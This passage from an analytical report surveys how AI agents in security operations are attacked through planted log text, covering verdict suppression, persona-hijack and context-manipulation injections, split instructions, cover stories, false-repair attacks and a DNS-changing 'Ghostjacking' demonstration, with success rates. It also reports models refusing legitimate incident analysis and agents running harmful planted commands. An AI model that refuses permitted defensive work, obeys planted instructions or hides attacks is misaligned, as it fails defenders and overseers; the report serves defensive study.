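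Cloudflare also saw models fail to return a usable verdict. When a script contained 1,000 or more of the added comments, two of the three most capable models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals instead of the required format. Cloudflare calls this "functional paralysis" and warns that an automated system might then never issue the command to block the script. Cloudflare doesn't report how often this happened. Its analysis of the share of a file that comments took up excluded malformed responses, which is sensible for measuring accuracy but omits the failures that matter for denial of analysis.

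Padding works better in files than in single log fields, because web servers commonly accept only a few kilobytes of headers per request. An attacker could compensate by sending many requests. An agent that retrieves every request from a suspicious address might collect thousands of long lines, and the important one may not fit in the model's context window. This is similar to flooding, but an attacker may need far fewer events to fill the context window than to tire out a team of analysts.

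### Refusals that no attacker planned

The clearest case of models refusing legitimate security work came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Hugging Face's triage, which uses language models, had helped detect the intrusion. To reconstruct it, the company wanted agents to read the complete record of the attackers' actions, which contained more than 17,000 events.

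Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first sent the attack material to leading models through their commercial interfaces. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attackers' control servers. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours and says such work would usually take days. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the first models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's later report says they "refused a large part of that work".

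The ordinary traces of a break-in were enough to cause refusals, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the attacking agents wrote anything for that purpose. A SOC that finds a refusal in its records therefore can't conclude from the refusal alone that an attacker wanted one. An attacker might also benefit from refusals without knowing that the SOC uses a language model.

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of how models respond to people defending networks, suggests that the problem is common. It used 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect computer systems from attack. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for system hardening (configuring a computer to resist attack).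 Scale Labs, which published the study, calls this a "safety-induced denial-of-service".

The study also found that models refused more often when users explained that they had authorisation. The researchers suspect that models treat such explanations as attempted manipulation, though the refusal rates alone can't confirm this. If the finding applies to SOC agents, a sentence in the system prompt saying that the work is defensive may not help and could lead to more refusals. It may not apply, because a triage agent receives long, structured instructions and a log record rather than a student's request for help, and newer models may refuse different requests.

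Anthropic's documentation acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work can also trigger a refusal in the "cyber" category. Anthropic doesn't publish how often this happens, but its billing rules suggest that it remains fairly common. The company charges for refusals that come before any output in only three categories, because it measures few false positives there, and "cyber" isn't one of them. It mainly recommends sending the refused request to another model.

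### Who is responsible for a refusal

Security researchers disagree about whether to blame the companies that make the models or the developers who build systems around them. John Scott-Railton, who studies spyware, blames refusals that are too broad. Frichette calls the test string an integration risk, "not a vulnerability in Claude itself". Such a risk arises when a developer puts untrusted input into a prompt without safeguards.

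On blindness, Frichette has a good argument. Anthropic had documented the refusal code and told developers to check for it. A program that ignored the code would also have mishandled a genuine refusal. No classifier can force a SOC to close an alert. ESET takes a similar view of GuardBreaker, and wants organisations to know what their tools do when a model refuses or can't finish.

But he places too little blame on Anthropic for the string. Anthropic chose a trigger that worked anywhere in the input, including in text strangers had written. It could instead have offered developers a setting in the request, which an outsider's log entry cannot change. Its later patch also shows that it could remove the hazard without waiting for every developer to add a filter.

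The argument over broad refusals became political after the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, as saying that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models shouldn't refuse what Chinese models will do. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that during an incident, defenders can't rely on tools that refuse to examine malicious code or get their accounts flagged. Delangue has an interest in this conclusion because his business depends on openly available models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

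Providers are also under pressure to refuse more. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after it learned of a way around Fable's cyber safeguards. A provider can therefore lose the right to distribute its model if it refuses too little, whereas refusing too much mainly inconveniences defenders. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, which proposes a framework for refusal policies, describes the choice as a hard dual-use problem because the same answer can help attackers or defenders. It adds that an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, so a policy that judges one request at a time may miss it.

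The model's provider is largely responsible for how often the model refuses material from a SOC, and Hugging Face's experience and the competition data suggest that this happens too often. The SOC, or the vendor that built its agent, is responsible for whether a refused alert goes to an analyst or disappears. Better refusal policies would have helped Hugging Face, whose staff knew about the refusals and lost time to them. Such policies would do less for a SOC whose code treats every alert without a verdict as harmless, because padding and ordinary outages also prevent verdicts.

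Narrower refusals that can handle text like GuardBreaker's would also be difficult to design. To examine that script, a model has to treat the weapons request as evidence rather than as a question from the user. If a provider relaxed its safeguards for anything submitted as a file to analyse, people who wanted the forbidden help could put their requests in files. The safeguard would have to distinguish evidence from instructions reliably, which current models can't do.

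## Log entries that lead the model to a harmless verdict

In verdict suppression, the agent calls an attack harmless or doesn't mention it. This shows none of the signs of denial of analysis, because the agent still returns a complete answer in the expected format. A pipeline that fails closed doesn't help either, because the check completes.

Researchers have measured this by planting text in test logs and comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. The planted text's success rate ranges from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the wording and the number of logs. The studies also define success differently, so a higher rate in one study doesn't always mean that the model missed more attacks.

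### Altered facts in three kinds of log

In September 2025, SpiderLabs, a research team at the security company LevelBlue, published an early demonstration, *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*. A consultant gave single log records to three language models, which he did not name, and asked for summaries. Each record contained a request to replace certain details with false ones and not mention the change, and all three models complied.

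The first record came from a web server and contained the request in its user agent field. The model's summary gave a false source address for the visit. The request also worked in the URL, which anyone can type into a browser. The second record came from SSH, a protocol for logging in to servers remotely, and the consultant put the request in the attempted username. The summary again gave the false address.

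The third record was the event Windows writes when a logon fails. The consultant expected little room for text because the documentation he found limited usernames to 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 characters in the username field and another 120 in the domain field. He spread the request over both fields. The resulting summary described a failed logon from a payroll computer at a false address and included advice to investigate that address.

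LevelBlue held back the third demonstration while it dealt with the vendor. In 2026, LevelBlue's *Scenario 3* named the vendor as Microsoft. LevelBlue had told Microsoft about the overlong fields, and Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. The decision is defensible for the fields themselves, since a log that keeps an attempted username in full is more accurate than one that cuts it short. The decision doesn't show how seriously Microsoft takes prompt injection in SOC tools.

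None of these summaries amounted to a harmless verdict. The failed logons still appeared as failed logons, and the web request was an ordinary page visit with no attack to hide. LevelBlue claims that attackers can also hide attacks, but its examples don't test this. The false details could still do harm, because an analyst who blocks the reported address blocks the wrong machine. The payroll example is closer to a decoy investigation. LevelBlue published one response for each record and no failed attempts, so the demonstrations show that such changes are possible but not how often they work.

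### Four kinds of injected text

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often planted text hides a real attack. They assumed an attacker outside the organisation who has no password and can't change a log after the SIEM has stored it. The attacker knows a language model reads the logs at some point but doesn't know how the SOC has worded its prompt. The model in the test has no tools, so the attacker can only make it give a wrong answer.

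For each condition, a program generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious. The malicious entries recorded attacks such as SQL injection, logins with stolen passwords, and DNS tunnelling, which smuggles data out in DNS lookups. The researchers planted text in one randomly chosen attacker-controlled field of each malicious entry and left the harmless entries unchanged.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then performed one of three tasks on each entry. It labelled the entry benign, suspicious or malicious, summarised it, or recommended a response. In the undefended version, the prompt gave the model a role and listed the log's fields as plain text, without any warning that outsiders might have written them. The researchers sorted the planted texts into four classes, with these success rates:

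| Class | What the text does | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | Orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Persona hijack | Claims to come from someone with authority, such as a SOC administrator | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Context manipulation | Imitates the structure of the log or prompt, for example with a false end marker followed by a finished verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
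| Obfuscated payload | Makes an instruction look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A label counted as a success for the attacker only if it was "benign", and a recommendation did if the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalating the case. With 120 malicious entries per condition, the main rates are uncertain by about seven to nine percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between the classes.

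Direct overrides are the best-known form of prompt injection, but they never produced a benign label. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models to resist the familiar phrase. Their simple simulation of a SOC model, based on success rates from earlier studies, had predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of the labels. An agent tested only with direct overrides could therefore get a perfect score and still be vulnerable.

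False claims of authority worked on 82 of the 120 malicious entries. One likely reason is that real triage prompts contain statements from people with authority that the model should use. Elastic's context note, for example, describes how analysts closed similar cases. A planted statement that an administrator has approved some activity looks much the same, except that it is in a field the attacker wrote. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the model still recognises the attack but weighs the evidence differently after reading the false claim.

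The failure of obfuscated payloads is less informative. The researchers left these instructions in plain text and only added a prefix that made them look encoded. Their example is a direct override with such a prefix, so it probably failed for the same reason as the overrides. The test doesn't show what a model would do with an instruction it had to decode first.

### How a summary can hide an attack without calling it harmless

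A model that labels a log entry outputs one word, and clear signs of SQL injection usually lead it to the right one. Writing a summary involves more choices, because the model must select which details to include and how strongly to word them. Planted text can influence any of these choices.

In the online shop example, the model might write only that a visitor requested a product page and that the server answered normally. Both statements would be true, but the summary would leave out the database code in the URL and the unusually large reply, and it would contain no verdict for an analyst to question.

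Pandey and Bhujang counted a summary as a success for the attacker if it accepted the planted instruction, omitted the attack or reached a benign verdict that the log contradicted. Context manipulation succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries, but 0% gave an explicit benign label. Instead, the model left out the attack, played it down or dismissed it as needing no action. A monitoring program that searched the summaries for benign labels would have missed nearly all of these failures.

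The paper's example of a successful attack doesn't fit this account. It is a summary that describes a SQL injection as routine traffic and says it "has been classified as benign". If no summary gave a benign label, the researchers must have counted only labels in some stricter format. The 96% therefore depends on a judgement about wording, while the 68% for labels comes from a simple count.

The test also made summarising unusually easy to disrupt. The model received one entry at a time, so the planted text was always a large part of its input, whereas a real summary may cover thousands of entries. The synthetic logs also lacked the truncated fields and formatting errors found in production logs, which could either break a planted instruction or make it harder to notice.

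None of the conditions tested the malicious entries without planted text, so the paper doesn't directly measure how often the model misses attacks without it. Such misses were probably rare, because the model caught every attack when the planted text was an obfuscated payload. The planted text therefore likely caused the high rates for the other classes. The researchers' defences reduced the average success rate across all tasks and classes from 26.6% to 11.8%.

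It is much less certain how far these results apply to other models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and was a small model even then. Models can also differ greatly in how they treat the same text. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested log entries that tell an agent to run commands, and found attack success rates from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% against Llama 3.3 70B.

### Instructions split across several entries

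A larger benchmark, LogInject, produced much higher rates. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) assembled 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 (one in five) contained adversarial text, and tested three production models on them. Attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2% without defences.

Those figures cover attacks with four goals: concealing activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking control of the output. Only concealment is verdict suppression. A false alarm does the opposite, although it may distract the SOC from something else. The average therefore doesn't estimate how many attacks were hidden, and it isn't directly comparable with the 68% or the 96% for GPT-4o-mini.

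In an attack the study calls context stitching, the attacker splits an instruction into fragments and plants them in several log entries. A filter that examines each entry separately may miss the instruction because no entry contains all of it, but the model reads the entries together and can reassemble it. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time, only seven points below the benchmark's overall average.

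An attacker can split an instruction across several web requests almost as easily as send it in one, but the fragments must reach the model in the same prompt. If the agent receives only the alert for the SQL injection, its prompt will contain at most one fragment, whereas an agent that retrieves every recent request from the suspicious address would collect them all, including those in harmless-looking requests that never raised an alert.

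The layered defences that Karanjai and colleagues tried cut the number of successful attacks by 90.4%, though some attacks still got through.

### How log volume dilutes an instruction

Many SOC tools search a large store of logs and give the model only the best matches, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Emerging Evaluations Project tested planted text in such a system, using five small open models run on local hardware. It put the text in the user-agent field of a web request. The models had to summarise signs of attacks on logins and of attempts to read files outside a website's own folders.

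The nine test conditions combined three log volumes with three ways of planting the text. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%, but the rate varied greatly between conditions.

| What the tester planted | Among 10 logs | Among 50 logs | Among 100 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry with a plain instruction | 60.4% | 0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| Several copies of the entry | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% |
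| One entry worded like a security event | 55.6% | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% |

A larger volume of logs can stop planted text from working in two ways. First, other entries may match the analyst's question better, so the search never passes the planted entry to the model. This happened with one plain entry among 100 logs, so its 0% success rate does not measure the model's resistance. Second, the model may read the instruction but give it less weight among so much other material. One plain entry among 50 logs reached the model in every run but never succeeded.

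Among ten logs, several copies of the instruction succeeded far less often than a single copy. Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models took the repeated text for noise, though it did not test this explanation. With larger volumes of logs, several copies succeeded more often than one, but still in no more than 14% of runs.

The pattern isn't entirely consistent with dilution, because when the tester worded the entry like a security event, the search never retrieved it from 50 logs but always retrieved it from 100. In each of the larger conditions with a single planted entry, the search retrieved the entry in every run or in none, which suggests that the runs used the same or very similar logs. If so, the hundreds of runs only show how the models behave with those logs, and other logs might give a different result.

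The overall rate of 16.1% also depends on the conditions the tester chose. The three conditions with ten logs average 43.2%, so a test with more small batches would have produced a much higher overall rate. Which of these rates is more relevant to a SOC depends on how many log entries its own agent normally reads at once.

Triage often leaves the model only a few log entries to read. Elastic's first agent receives one alert with selected fields and a context note. Emerging Evaluations Project points out that small batches also occur at quiet times and in smaller organisations, which may have fewer analysts to double-check a summary. An attacker can further improve the chance of success by using words likely to appear in the analyst's question, so that the search ranks the planted entry highly.

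Giving the model more logs is an unreliable defence. If a SOC adds harmless entries to weaken a possible injected instruction, they can also dilute the evidence of the attack, as may have happened in Cloudflare's largest scripts. The model could then ignore the instruction but still miss the attack.

The five models also behaved very differently. Qwen 2.5 7B followed the instruction in every run with a single planted entry among ten logs, whether or not the entry was worded like a security event. Across all nine conditions, it followed the instruction 26.4% of the time on average, compared with 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini. Phi-3 Mini may have ignored the attacker because it is worse at following instructions in general, including the analyst's, so a low rate isn't necessarily a reason to choose a model.

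### What each study counted as success

The studies use the phrase "attack success" for outcomes that would affect a SOC quite differently.

| Study | What counted as success | Would the SOC miss an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| LevelBlue | The summary contains a false detail | Not directly, because the event is still in the summary |
| Pandey and Bhujang, labels | The model calls a malicious entry benign | Yes, if code closes the alert on that label |
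| Pandey and Bhujang, summaries | The summary accepts the instruction, omits the attack or judges it benign | Often, if the analyst reads only the summary |
| Karanjai and colleagues | The attack achieves one of four goals | Only where the goal is concealment |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | The summary passes on the attacker's contact address, judging by the published examples | Probably not, because those examples warn of a critical anomaly |

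The last row changes how to read the 60.4%. In the published examples, the models reported a serious problem and told the analyst to contact an email address that the attacker had supplied. That could be dangerous, since the analyst might send the attacker details of the investigation, but the analyst would still know that something was wrong. These results are good evidence about when a model follows planted text, but weak evidence about how often that text leads it to a harmless verdict.

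Counting only benign verdicts as successful attacks can also understate the damage. Many SOCs examine malicious items before suspicious ones, so downgrading an item from malicious to suspicious delays the response. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of misleading text inside malware, therefore measures downgrades and loss of confidence as well as benign verdicts. In Pandey and Bhujang's labelling test, downgrades were rare, at less than 8% in every condition.

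Some models give the wrong answer with a caveat, and a tester has to decide whether the attack still counts as a success. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) count an attacker-induced error as a success unless the model gives a warning specific enough to lead the examiner to the error. They chose this strict rule because people tend to check automated results less carefully than their own work. The rule suits a busy SOC, where an analyst is unlikely to follow up a vague remark that the evidence may be incomplete.

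A model's ordinary mistakes can inflate the measured success rate of an injection if the tester has no baseline. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, closed 31 of 59 alerts that showed it evidence of an attack and contained no injected text. The larger Gemini 4 closed 21. A tester who added an ineffective instruction to every alert and counted each closure as a success would have reported success rates of 53% and 36%.

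Malformed answers can also distort a result in the other direction, making a model look more resistant than it is. In Wolf Solutions' *The Smarter the Model, the Easier to Fool*, an undated blog post about small open models, one model seemed to resist all eight planted texts because it returned unusable output for everything, including ordinary attacks. When the blogger ran a higher-precision version of the same model, its partial answers showed attempts to comply with every planted text.

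### Commands and cover stories on newer models

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker uses planted text to tell the model what to conclude. An attacker can also plant a false explanation of the activity and let the model draw the conclusion. Breitinger and colleagues make the same distinction between text that acts on the reader and text that changes what the evidence appears to show. A false explanation can also mislead a human, and it contains no instructions for a detector to find.

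The evidence on models from late 2026 is thin, but it suggests that this distinction has become important. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 with both kinds of text, in logs from a simulated company. Unlike in the undefended tests on GPT-4o-mini, the prompt told the models to treat every field as untrusted data.

Fixed commands almost never worked. They included orders to classify the activity as benign or disregard earlier instructions, and a fake tool call. The planted text appeared in every field of the attack's events that an attacker could write to. Flash-lite closed one case because of the text but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none, and it rated some cases that contained the commands as malicious. For these models, a crude injection could make an attack easier to notice.

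A second language model, acting as an adaptive attacker, did considerably better. It wrote text for fields such as the command line or the user agent, was told only whether the alert had been closed, and tried again if it had not. The texts that worked were cover stories. One described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent repair, another made a command look like a routine health check, and a third added a ticket number to a written justification.

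| Model | Attack cases closed without planted text | Of the rest, closed after one attempt | Closed after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 22% | 56% within eight attempts |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 17% | 17% within four attempts |

The percentages are based on few cases. Excluding those that Gemini 4 closed unaided, only 24 remained, so 17% means about four attacks. The paper is also a preprint by a single author testing his own design, and its simulated company has far more attacks than a real one. Still, it compares commands and cover stories using the same models and a similar setting, which is more informative than comparing separate studies.

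Wolf Solutions reports a similar pattern, though with only eight planted texts and a few runs per model. An older 8-billion-parameter security model from Cisco rated all eight as informational, the lowest severity. Qwen 3.5 9B, one of the newer models in the test, flagged four as threats and identified the instructions in them. Those four were mostly blunt commands and did not include the false message from an administrator or the politely worded request about a routine password change.

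Some models in the same test recognised an attack and dismissed it anyway. A 32-billion-parameter model correctly described an attempt to steal a server's password file, then rated it informational with 95% confidence. A SOC that forwards only the severity rating would lose the correct description. The result for Qwen 3.5 counts against the claim in the blog's title that smarter models are easier to fool.

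Cover stories are hard for an agent to reject because triage depends on finding innocent explanations. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) includes a prompt which states that a false-positive verdict closes the alert, possibly without further human review. The model may give that verdict if the evidence "affirmatively" explains the activity as benign. This rule is sensible when the evidence is genuine, but an attacker's cover story can also satisfy it unless the agent checks for the claimed repair or ticket in a system that the attacker doesn't control.

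A plausible claim doesn't always mislead the model, however. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which comments claiming that the code had already been audited had no significant effect on eight code-review models. Such claims may be less effective in code because the model can check them against what the program does. A log entry often omits a command's purpose, so the same action could be part of an attack or an engineer's urgent repair.

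An attacker outside the SOC normally can't see its verdicts, and so can't use them to refine a story as the second model did. Practising on another model may partly make up for this. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* replayed the adaptive attacker's texts against a small Qwen model that the author had trained for triage. That model closed attack cases in 28% of prompts, both without planted text and with the fixed commands. The share rose to 36–40% with texts written to fool the two Gemini models.

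## Log entries that direct the agent's tools

The models in the experiments on verdict suppression could only produce text. When Pandey and Bhujang asked their model how to respond to an attack, it gave advice for someone else to carry out. Many SOC agents have tools that let them close cases, disconnect machines, block addresses, reset accounts or change settings. Text in a log entry can influence which tool an agent uses and on what target.

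Some of these actions damage the monitoring. Closing the case about a real attack hides it from the analysts. If the agent isolates the wrong machine, it causes an outage and leaves the compromised machine connected. If the isolated machine forwards logs, the SOC loses the telemetry that passes through it. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), which proposes a safer design for response agents, notes that one decision to block an address may take effect on every computer the SOC manages. The SOC would then be causing a denial of service in its own organisation.

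An agent that changes the DNS record for the shop's website can route visitors around the firewall whose logs the SOC reads. A decoy uses up the agent's steps and may also take up hours of an analyst's time.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. Only one of the four main studies, a simulation of incident response, tested agents on work that a SOC does. Two others tested agents for IT operations, which keep software running, and the fourth tested coding agents. None of the experiments below gave an agent a tool for closing cases, although in a pipeline like Elastic's, a confident verdict of "harmless" has the same effect.

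### Planted commands and false evidence

A planted command tells the agent to take a specific action, while false evidence describes a nonexistent fault or finding to make a harmful action look like the right fix. At the online shop, an attacker might order the agent to switch off a firewall rule, or might add log entries that make the rule appear to be blocking paying customers. Either could lead the agent to switch off the rule, but in the second case it would be trying to do its assigned job.

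False evidence gives the agent a reason to act, whereas the cover stories that misled triage models gave a reason to leave something alone.

Much planted text combines a cover story with a command. It may begin with an invented fault and end with the command that supposedly fixes it, or present a command as a step in the company's own repair procedure. If the action would be sensible were the log entry true, reading the entry more carefully won't protect the agent. It has to check the claim elsewhere, as it would with a cover story alone.

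### Errors provoked to carry a false repair

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, is the most thorough study of false evidence. AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations", uses agents to find the cause of faults in running software and propose or make repairs. The researchers assumed an attacker who could use the target's public website like anyone else, but had no privileged account and didn't know which agent or model read the telemetry.

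An attacker who can't edit the logs can still cause errors. Engineers want error records to include the input that caused the failure so they can find the fault.

The researchers built a tool, AIOpsDoom, that gets an attacker's text into telemetry in two stages. A crawler first records which parts of the site accept input. A fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed input, then repeats the crawler's requests with the attacker's text in each field in turn, including headers, cookies and form values. It also requests pages that don't exist and puts the text in the address, in case the software logs nothing else. Because agents often read only the most recent telemetry, the fuzzer shuffles its requests so that each kind might be among the latest. Against one application, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries that contained the text.

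The errors also start the investigation. In the main experiment, more than 100 failed requests within 60 seconds set off an alert, and the fuzzer's traffic alone was enough to reach that threshold. The agent then found a real burst of errors in the telemetry, along with text presented as their explanation.

That text gave a false cause and a matching repair. The researchers used three harmful repairs: adding the attacker's software source to the server, downgrading a program to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. They call the method adversarial reward hacking. Reward hacking usually means that a system finds a shortcut that satisfies its stated goal but not the purpose behind it. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut by giving the agent an easy answer to the problem it has to solve.

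The experiment used two agent designs from an established benchmark, ReAct and Flash. Flash also supervises the workflow and takes past failures into account. Each ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, in three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking system. Each combination was tested five times with each of three harmful repairs, for a total of 180 trials. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of them.

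The success rate depended partly on what the software logged. It was 97% for the social network, whose telemetry had many places where the attacker could insert text. It was 92% for the shop, which produced a lot of telemetry that the attacker couldn't influence, so the agent was less likely to read a planted entry. It was 82% for the hotel system, which recorded only the addresses of requests, in an encoding that garbled the injected text.

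The results also varied by model. GPT-4o chose the attacker's repair in 96% of trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. Even the Flash agent, running on GPT-4.1, chose it in 82.2%. The two models date from 2024 and 2025, and the study doesn't show how current ones would do.

A trial counted as a success if another OpenAI model judged that the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% is therefore the rate at which agents proposed the attacker's repair, and in an organisation where an engineer approves each repair, the engineer would reject some. But the agents made the engineer's job harder. In one example, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the attacker's text hadn't mentioned, and added it to the false diagnosis. An engineer who checked that detail would have found it correct.

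For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues attached a harmful repair to ten standard prompt injections and planted them in the same way. They used the combination of application, agent and model that had been easiest to attack, and switched off the provider's external safeguards. None of the injections worked. In 53.6% of the runs, the agent recognised a malicious actor and proposed countermeasures.

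This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of false evidence. Several of the ten injections were excuses written for chatbots, such as a claim to be writing fiction, and looked out of place in a server log, while the false evidence was written for the specific application. The experiment shows that text works far better when it fits the agent's task, but not how well a command would work if the attacker tailored it as carefully.

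The attack can also work without an alert. When the researchers ran the hardest pairing, Flash on GPT-4.1, on a schedule to look for anomalies, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

The same study contains incidental evidence about decoys. The applications had no faults of their own, so every agent was investigating a problem that the attacker had created. In the scheduled runs, the agents took 12 to 21 steps on average, depending on the application. In 42.9% of the runs with standard injections, the agent ignored the planted text but still proposed a repair for the errors that the fuzzer had caused, so the decoy worked even though the injection failed. It is unclear how much this would hurt a SOC, because an organisation can run many agents at once but can't multiply the analysts who read their reports in the same way.

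Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over easily to security operations, because agents there read the same telemetry in much the same way, but they leave testing this to future research. The attack may not carry over so easily, because a burst of errors that an IT operations agent would read as a software fault could, if full of strange text, just as strongly suggest an attacker to a SOC agent. An attacker would probably have to invent a security finding instead of a software fault. The researchers' defence, which replaces outsiders' words with neutral labels before the agent reads them, should work in either setting if the SOC can identify the fields that contain those words.

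### Commands in cloud logs

*LogJack*, a benchmark by Shah, tests agents against commands that an attacker has tailored to their task. The agents debug systems in Amazon's cloud, which is also IT operations work. The attacker needs only the access of an ordinary user whose input can make an application fail.

Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in realistic logs, error reports and records of automated software builds. Some were blatant, some looked like steps from a company's repair manual, and others split the command over several lines or hid it in structured data. An agent that obeyed would give the attacker more permissions, hand over data, change settings, create new cloud resources or run the attacker's code.

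The agents could read the records and issue any command. The test program intercepted and classified the commands without running them, and ended each conversation at the first dangerous one. Shah tested each of eight models five times on every text, for 160 trials per model. Shah then repeated the test, instructing the agent in the prompt to report its findings and not to execute any fixes.

| Model | Issued the planted command exactly | Issued any dangerous command | Flagged the injection | Issued the planted command although told not to execute fixes |
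|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% | 0% |

Wording made a large difference here too. GPT-4o resisted one of the blatant texts in all five trials, but it obeyed a text citing a made-up repair procedure all five times. Devstral's justification for one of its commands was that the logs documented the solution. Commercial filters also missed nearly all of these texts.

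The one-sentence instruction not to execute fixes reduced the rate at which seven of the eight models obeyed the planted text to below 2%, but Llama still obeyed the text in nearly a third of trials. The instruction also rules out the automatic repairs for which a team may have bought the agent. A SOC that wants only reports can enforce that more firmly by giving the agent read-only tools.

Ten harmless records served as a control. Some were reports on incidents that engineers had already resolved, with the repair steps listed as completed. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials with these records, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18%. Part of Llama's 99.4% therefore reflects a general tendency to run whatever commands it reads, which would be a hazard even without an attacker. When the prompt forbade fixes, no model issued a dangerous command on the harmless records.

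Shah acknowledges that the benchmark has limits. One person wrote all the texts, the benchmark used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands, and an agent in real use may have fewer tools. The results are better for comparing models than for estimating how often an attack on a particular company would succeed.

### Noticing an injection and resisting it

Shah's results suggest that a model can recognise planted text and still not be safe from it. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the injection in 115 of its 160 trials and never issued the planted command, yet in 31 trials it issued some other dangerous command. It had come up with these commands itself while investigating or trying to fix the problem. Shah concludes that noticing an injection and resisting it are separate abilities.

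The totals alone don't prove this. Since 115 and 31 add up to less than 160, Sonnet might have flagged the injection in some trials and issued the commands in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides a clearer example of a model noticing an attack and still carrying out part of it. It called a planted text suspicious and removed the part of the command that would have sent data to an outside address, but issued the rest, which would change a setting in a live system.

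A model can also resist an injection without flagging it. Qwen3 Coder Next flagged the injection in 14 of its 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 66, so it did neither in at least 80. It may have missed the planted text or treated it as irrelevant. An evaluation that counts only warnings would not detect this resistance.

Not every dangerous command can be blamed on the attacker. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often with harmless records (18%) as with attacks (15.6%), so it seems to issue them whether or not there is an attack. Sonnet issued none in its 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted texts probably did contribute to the 31. These comparisons are rough because the harmless records described different problems.

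An agent's warning about planted text is little evidence that its next action is safe. SOC analysts therefore also need to check what the agent did before and after the warning, even though "prompt injection detected" in a case may reasonably lead them to assume that the agent has dealt with it.

### A blocked request that changed a website's address

At DEF CON on 9 August 2026, researchers from Tenet, an Israeli start-up, showed how a failed attack can reach an AI agent through the log entry that records the failure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026).

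The main demonstration involved Cloudflare, whose firewall stands between many websites and their visitors. The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block, with planted text in the user-agent header, and the firewall logs the request word for word. The text is disguised as the output of a security scanner that has found a problem with the site's DNS settings. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent changes the settings and reports that it has resolved the issue. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* explains that the new settings allow the attacker to receive the company's web and email traffic.

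This is an almost pure case of false evidence. The firewall and the log worked as they should. The agent could do harm because it had permission both to read the firewall's records and to change the domain's settings.

Traffic to the attacker's server no longer passes through the company's firewall, so the SOC loses its record of that traffic. The change looks like routine maintenance because it comes from an agent with valid access. Anyone who reads only the agent's report will believe that a problem has just been fixed.

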